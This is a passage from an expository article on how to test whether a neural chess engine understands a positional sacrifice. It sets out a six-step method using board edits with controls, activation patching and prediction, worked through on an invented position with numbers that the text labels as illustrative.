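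Players rated under 2000 did significantly better with the move suited to human play than with Stockfish's. The gap was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings and disappeared among the strongest players. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference, so the gap would be far smaller in ordinary games. In their simulations on random positions, the gap was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400.

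Nobody in this study was trying to learn a concept, but it is relevant to interpreting a failure to learn one. A club player who copied AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would probably lose more games, because the compensation is only useful to someone who can keep up the pressure. Those losses would not be evidence against the sacrifice. Grandmasters were a sensible choice for the teaching experiment because they are more likely to have the skill to use what they learn.

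The study also had people play on and recorded their results, which agreement with an engine doesn't measure. Doing the same for AlphaZero's concepts would require many games. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that detecting the differences they found in random positions could take tens of thousands of human games, so they tested only positions with a large expected gap.

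## How to test a single unusual move

The teaching experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than move quality, and the other kinds of evidence are also incomplete on their own. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 recent chess studies by topic and found that 63 examined move choice and only 17 examined longer-term planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn against treating a good move as evidence of the reasoning behind it.

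A verdict on one surprising move therefore needs several tests together. The following invented position, with White to move, gives them something to work on:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | g1 | g8 |
| Queen | e2 | b8 |
| Rooks | b1, f1 | e8, f8 |
| Bishops | e3 | b7, e7 |
| Knight | d5 | none |
| Pawns | a2, c4, e4, f2, g2, h2 | a7, d6, e5, f7, g7, h7 |

White's rook takes the bishop on b7, and Black's queen takes the rook. White has given up a rook for a bishop, and the supposed compensation is the knight on d5. No black pawn can advance to attack the knight. The bishop on b7 was the only piece Black could have traded evenly for it, since Black's other bishop moves on dark squares and can never reach d5.

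Suppose a neural chess engine plays this sacrifice. A tester can examine it in six steps:

| Step | Result that favours understanding | Result that favours an arbitrary preference | Result that favours plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the sacrifice with the best ordinary move | The sacrifice is clearly better | The two are about equal | The sacrifice is clearly worse |
| 2. Turn off the search | The network already prefers the sacrifice | Nothing definite | The network overrates the position after the sacrifice |
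| 3. Ask independently trained networks | Most prefer it | They split | Others reject it, or all share the mistake |
| 4. Remove the compensation from the board | The preference disappears | Nothing definite | The engine still sacrifices, and now loses by it |
| 5. Interfere with the matching information inside the network | The preference weakens | Nothing definite | The preference depends on something irrelevant |
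| 6. Predict the engine's choice in new positions | Predictions based on the compensation come true | Predictions fail for another training run | The engine repeats the sacrifice where it fails |

### Whether the move is good and who prefers it

Step 1 requires a deep search by an engine unrelated to the one under test. Stockfish is the obvious choice for a move by Leela, although its developers have trained its networks partly on Leela's data, so the two could share some errors. If the search finds a forced line that wins the material back, the move is a sham sacrifice, and the later steps would only test tactics.

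Testing a move at one search depth isn't enough, because the engine's preferred move can change when it searches deeper. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish rank likely moves at depths 14 and 21 in nearly 90,000 positions from strong players' online games. The two searches agreed on the best move in only 67.8 per cent of the positions. Many of the changes were probably between moves of similar value, but a tester should still increase the depth until the gap in evaluation between the sacrifice and the best ordinary move stops changing much.

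The tester should also have engines play games from both positions, with enough variation that the games don't repeat. If White wins 20 per cent of the games, draws 70 and loses 10, about 220 games from each position are enough to measure the difference in expected score to within five percentage points. Measuring it to within two points takes about 1,400 games from each. The result applies only to the opponents who played those games, so at least some of them should be engines that defend well when they have a rook for a bishop.

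For step 2, the tester records the policy head's probability for the sacrifice and the value head's estimates after the sacrifice and after the best ordinary move. If neither output favours the sacrifice and the engine finds it only after a long search, the move came from calculation and isn't evidence of intuition, even if it is excellent.

Step 3 repeats the comparison between training runs that showed AlphaZero's choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez was arbitrary. Leela has many public networks to compare, but they often weren't trained independently. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela network, so it could have learned that network's habits. Agreement between two such networks is weaker evidence than agreement between two runs that each started from random weights and generated their own games.

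### Removing the compensation

The tester edits the board so that the supposed reason for the move no longer holds, then checks whether the engine still prefers the move. For example, if the engine sacrifices material because nothing can dislodge its knight, it should stop preferring the sacrifice once the opponent can dislodge the knight.

Most quick edits to a position change too much. Petrosian's knight, for example, was heading for d5, where no white pawn could attack it. Moving White's pawn from e5 back to e4 would guard that square, but it would also let White's d-pawn advance to d5 with support, attacking the sacrificed rook and the knight at once. An engine might avoid the sacrifice because of that threat, even if its evaluation took no account of the knight's future.

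A usable edit meets several conditions:

- The position is legal and looks like one from a real game.
- Material stays the same by the usual piece values.
- The sacrifice and the recapture are still possible.
- The edit creates no new tactic and leaves no piece undefended.
- A long search and test games confirm that the sacrifice has become worse than an ordinary move.

In the invented position, the tester can move Black's pawn from a7 to c7, so that it can advance to c6 and drive the knight away. But this also removes the enemy pawn facing White's a-pawn. To avoid that side effect, the tester can instead replace Black's bishop on e7 with a knight, which Black can trade for White's knight. If the preference disappears after each edit, the a-pawn can't be the whole explanation.

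Each edit also needs a control, which is a similar change that shouldn't affect the compensation. For the pawn edit, the tester can move the same pawn from a7 to a6, where it still can't chase the knight. For the piece swap, the tester can move Black's bishop from e7 to d8, where it still can't reach d5. No edit is completely irrelevant in chess, so the tester has to use the long search to confirm that the controls barely change the gap.

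Without controls, a changed move is hard to interpret. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tests language models on variants of 25 puzzles, with each variant made by shifting a king or a pawn. The chosen move changed in 96 per cent of the variants. This shows that the models are sensitive to the board, but a model that reacted erratically to every small change would score about the same. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, addresses this by comparing events that flip a single disc with a matched legal control.

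The closest precedent in chess is *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017), which trained a network to choose the better of two positions. The paper tested the network on hand-made pairs that were nearly identical except for one feature, such as a safe king, a pair of bishops or an isolated pawn. It reports that the network understood all of these features, but gives no scores. It also found that the network favoured positional sacrifices that grandmasters had played, but it didn't edit those positions to remove the compensation for the lost material. The network might therefore have recognised a safe king in the first test but chosen the sacrifices for an unrelated reason.

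### Measuring the change

For any position *s*, the engine's preference for the sacrifice is the gap

*G*(*s*) = *V*(*s*, sacrifice) − *V*(*s*, best other move)

where *V* is White's expected score after the move. The gap is better than the value of the sacrifice alone because an edit can make White's whole position better or worse. Such a change affects both terms and largely cancels out.

Call the original position *s*₀, the position without the compensation *s*₁ and the control *s*₂. The effect of removing the compensation is the change after the relevant edit minus the change after the control:

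*D* = [*G*(*s*₁) − *G*(*s*₀)] − [*G*(*s*₂) − *G*(*s*₀)]

A clearly negative *D* means that the preference depends on what the edit removed. The original gap, *G*(*s*₀), cancels out of *D*, leaving *G*(*s*₁) − *G*(*s*₂). The tester should still record *G*(*s*₀), because if *G*(*s*₂) is far from it, either the control wasn't harmless or the network is unstable in this kind of position.

*D* should also be about the right size. The tester can check this by comparing it with the values of *D* calculated from the long search and the test games. If the engine's gap falls by two points when the true gap falls by twelve, the engine responds to the change but far too weakly.

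A gap can shrink for the wrong reason if the edit gives White a strong new alternative, so the tester should report both values as well as the difference. Jenner and colleagues guarded against this problem by discarding puzzle changes that made the position much better for the player to move. The same calculation works for the policy head if *V* is replaced by the logarithm of each move's probability, which removes the influence of the other legal moves.

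Leela's networks normally receive the last eight positions of the game, but an edited position has no history. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the gap with blank boards, copies of the current board and made-up histories. Usually this made little difference, but in some positions the output changed a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network further until it no longer needed a history. A tester who can't do that should at least give the original and edited positions the same kind of artificial history.

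Someone who hasn't seen the engine's responses should choose the edits and finalize the list before anyone runs the network. Otherwise it is too easy to keep only the edits that worked. If the edits had no real effect and were independent, ten negative values of *D* out of ten would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Edits to one position overlap, so the true probability is higher, and including the same kind of sacrifice in other positions helps.

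### Interfering with the network

The edited boards also provide the activations for patching in step 5. Patching activations from the board with a pawn on c7 into the original position should lower the probability of the sacrifice, and patching in the opposite direction should restore it.

If the researchers have a feature that seems to mean "no pawn can attack this knight", they can subtract its direction from the activations, as Lin and colleagues do with their own features, and measure how much the probability of the sacrifice falls.

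Almost any large change to a network's activations disturbs it, so the tester needs to compare the chosen direction with random control directions of the same length, added at the same layer and squares. The controls show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares its safety directions with 50 random ones for this reason. If the chosen direction has a larger effect than all 50, the probability of that by chance is about 2 per cent.

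Random directions are a fairly weak control, because most of them don't line up with anything the network uses. A stronger control is a feature that is as active as the knight feature but unrelated to the knight, such as one that marks White's king. The tester should also remove the knight feature on the board with the pawn on c7. This should have little effect, because the knight is no longer safe from pawns there and the feature should already be weak.

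Probes need a different control, a copy of the network with random parameters, like the one used to check the look-ahead probe. If a probe for the safe knight does as well on that copy, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

A failure at this step proves little, because other layers may hold copies of the same information. A strong result in step 4 should therefore outweigh a weak one here.

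### Predicting the next sacrifice

Someone who has already seen a move can always find an explanation that fits it. In step 6, the tester therefore predicts the engine's choices in new positions before anyone looks at what it chose. A tester could collect 40 positions in which a white rook can take the bishop that challenges a central knight, with lasting compensation for White in only half of them. Guessing would get 20 right on average, and 27 or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

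The set should include positions where other explanations lead to different predictions. For example, the engine may just favor moves that break up a pair of bishops. To test this, Black should have two bishops and a pawn that can chase the knight in some positions, and a single bishop and no such pawn in others. Correct predictions show only that the tester has found the engine's rule, so the tester still needs to play test games to find out whether the rule leads to good moves.

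### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the reference engine gives White an expected score of 56 per cent after the rook takes the bishop and 51 per cent after the best ordinary move. In 400 games from each position, the sacrifice scores 5.5 points more, with a margin of error of 3.7. The policy head gives it 31 per cent, its highest probability for any move, and five out of six independently trained networks also prefer it. All these figures are invented, as are the value head's estimates for the edited boards:

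| Position | After the sacrifice | After the best other move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 52% | +5 |
| Black's pawn on c7 instead of a7 | 46% | 53% | −7 |
| Control: that pawn on a6 | 56% | 52% | +4 |
| Black's knight on e7 instead of the bishop | 45% | 51% | −6 |
| Control: that bishop on d8 | 58% | 52% | +6 |

For the pawn edit, the gap changes by −12 points and by −1 in the control, so *D* is −11. For the piece swap, the changes are −11 and +1, so *D* is −12. The reference engine gives −10 and −11. The network therefore prefers the sacrifice when nothing can dislodge the knight, and its preference shifts by about the right amount.

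The tester then removes a feature for the safe knight, and the probability of the sacrifice falls from 31 to 12 per cent. Removing each of 50 random directions instead leaves it at 25 per cent or higher. The tester also correctly predicts the engine's choice in 33 of 40 new positions. Together, these results would be strong evidence of understanding, at least for this type of sacrifice.

Suppose instead that the gap stays at +4 with the pawn on c7 and falls to −6 only with the knight on e7. The network still favors the sacrifice even though the pawn would soon chase White's knight away. The piece swap also left Black without a pair of bishops, so the network may have favored the sacrifice because it breaks up the pair. If so, it played the right move in the original position for the wrong reason. Neither the first three steps nor either edit alone could have revealed this.

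The network might also detect the point of the sacrifice but still give the move a low probability. Suppose the policy head gives it only 3 per cent, but several later layers rank it first and the value head rates the resulting position above the alternatives. If the relevant edits also remove the move's lead in those layers, the network had connected the sacrifice with the safe knight before something else outweighed it. This would be a positional version of the discarded puzzle solutions. The full engine may still play the sacrifice, because the search can select a move despite its low policy probability.

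| Gap in step 1 | The network and other runs | Edits and later steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | The network prefers the sacrifice, and most other runs agree | The preference falls only when the compensation goes, and predictions hold | Understanding |
| Clearly positive | The network prefers the sacrifice | The preference survives without the compensation, or falls as much after the controls | Right move, wrong reason |
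| Clearly positive | A later layer prefers the sacrifice, but the final output rejects it | The layer's preference falls when the compensation goes | Known but overridden |
| Clearly positive | Neither the layers nor the outputs prefer it | Only a long search finds it | Calculation |
| Near zero | Runs split | Any result | Arbitrary preference, perhaps between two well-understood moves |
| Near zero | Runs agree | Any result | Undecided: a slight advantage or a shared bias |
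| Clearly negative | Other runs reject the sacrifice | Any result | An error of this training run |
| Clearly negative | Other runs agree | Any result | A shared error |

### Why researchers use tactical puzzles

Nobody seems to have taken a positional sacrifice through all six steps. Most of the experiments inside chess networks use tactical puzzles because each puzzle has one winning move, so a computer can check the answer. Puzzles also have a known continuation, which patching and probing for future moves require. Even suitable puzzles can be scarce. To compare two lines of play, Cruz needed puzzles whose best line was exactly three moves long and didn't end in checkmate.

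A tablebase can't evaluate a positional sacrifice because there are too many pieces on the board, and no forced line shows whether the move is correct. If the sacrifice and the alternative move both draw with perfect play, we can compare them only by their results against specified opponents, and measuring those takes hundreds of games.

Positional sacrifices are hard even to find automatically. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists 426,349 sacrifice puzzles, but it defines a sacrifice as giving up material in the short term to gain an advantage after a forced sequence, which is close to Spielmann's sham sacrifice. Carlson labelled many kinds of move by computer but left out sacrifices, because whether a player has really given up material depends on the search depth, and "compensation" is a matter of judgement. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a network that plays in a requested style and uses a program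 to summarise each game in numbers. In the paper's example, White gives up a pawn early for faster development, yet the summary lists no sacrifices and no pawns invested.

Several collections contain useful material:

| Collection | Contents | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,500 positions in 15 themes, such as knight outposts and open files | A focus on sacrifices |
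| *Open sourced positional puzzles* | 2,200 positions with positional best moves, sorted by theme and difficulty | Matched edits and controls |
| Ramachess | 1,575 engine games tagged "exchange sacrifice" | A stated rule for the tag |
| *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* | 16 rook and knight sacrifices by one world champion, checked with Stockfish 14 | Enough cases, and unsound ones |

*Strategic Test Suite (STS)* by jomega explains that Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan designed the suite, which dates from about 2008, to help programmers assess an engine's grasp of strategy. Three strong players helped choose the positions in *Open sourced positional puzzles*, which notes that positional puzzles are much rarer than tactical ones. Ramachess' *Top Chess Engines* covers games between Stockfish and other engines since 2024. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) takes its examples from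 a popular chess commentator.

Collections of sacrifices tend to favour those that worked. *Attacking and sacrifice games* (Friedel, 2025) describes a free tool by the engine programmer Ed Schröder that searches a database for short games with daring sacrifices and attacks on the king. The tool would be a good source of candidates, but a network that always sacrificed would do well on a test made only from such games. A test can also mislead if it treats an engine's score as the right answer, as *ChessQA* (2025) does when testing positional judgement. A network that correctly recognised a fortress would lose marks whenever the reference engine missed it.

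A suitable dataset would start from a random sample of games and a written definition of a sacrifice. Each entry would give the position, the sacrifice, the best ordinary move, the supposed compensation, two edits to the position that remove that compensation, and two controls. The dataset would include unsound sacrifices that look sound. Entries could be sorted using the chapter topics in Merijn van Delft's book on positional sacrifices, which include open files, pawn structure, squares of one colour and domination. Some types of compensation should be left out of any training set entirely, to avoid repeating AlphaZero's narrow success on fortresses.

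Testing 500 entries, with five versions of each position, two moves per version and 220 games per move, would take 1.1 million games. That is a small fraction of the number AlphaZero played in training, so a well-equipped research group could manage it. Choosing 1,000 relevant edits and 1,000 controls by hand would probably be harder.
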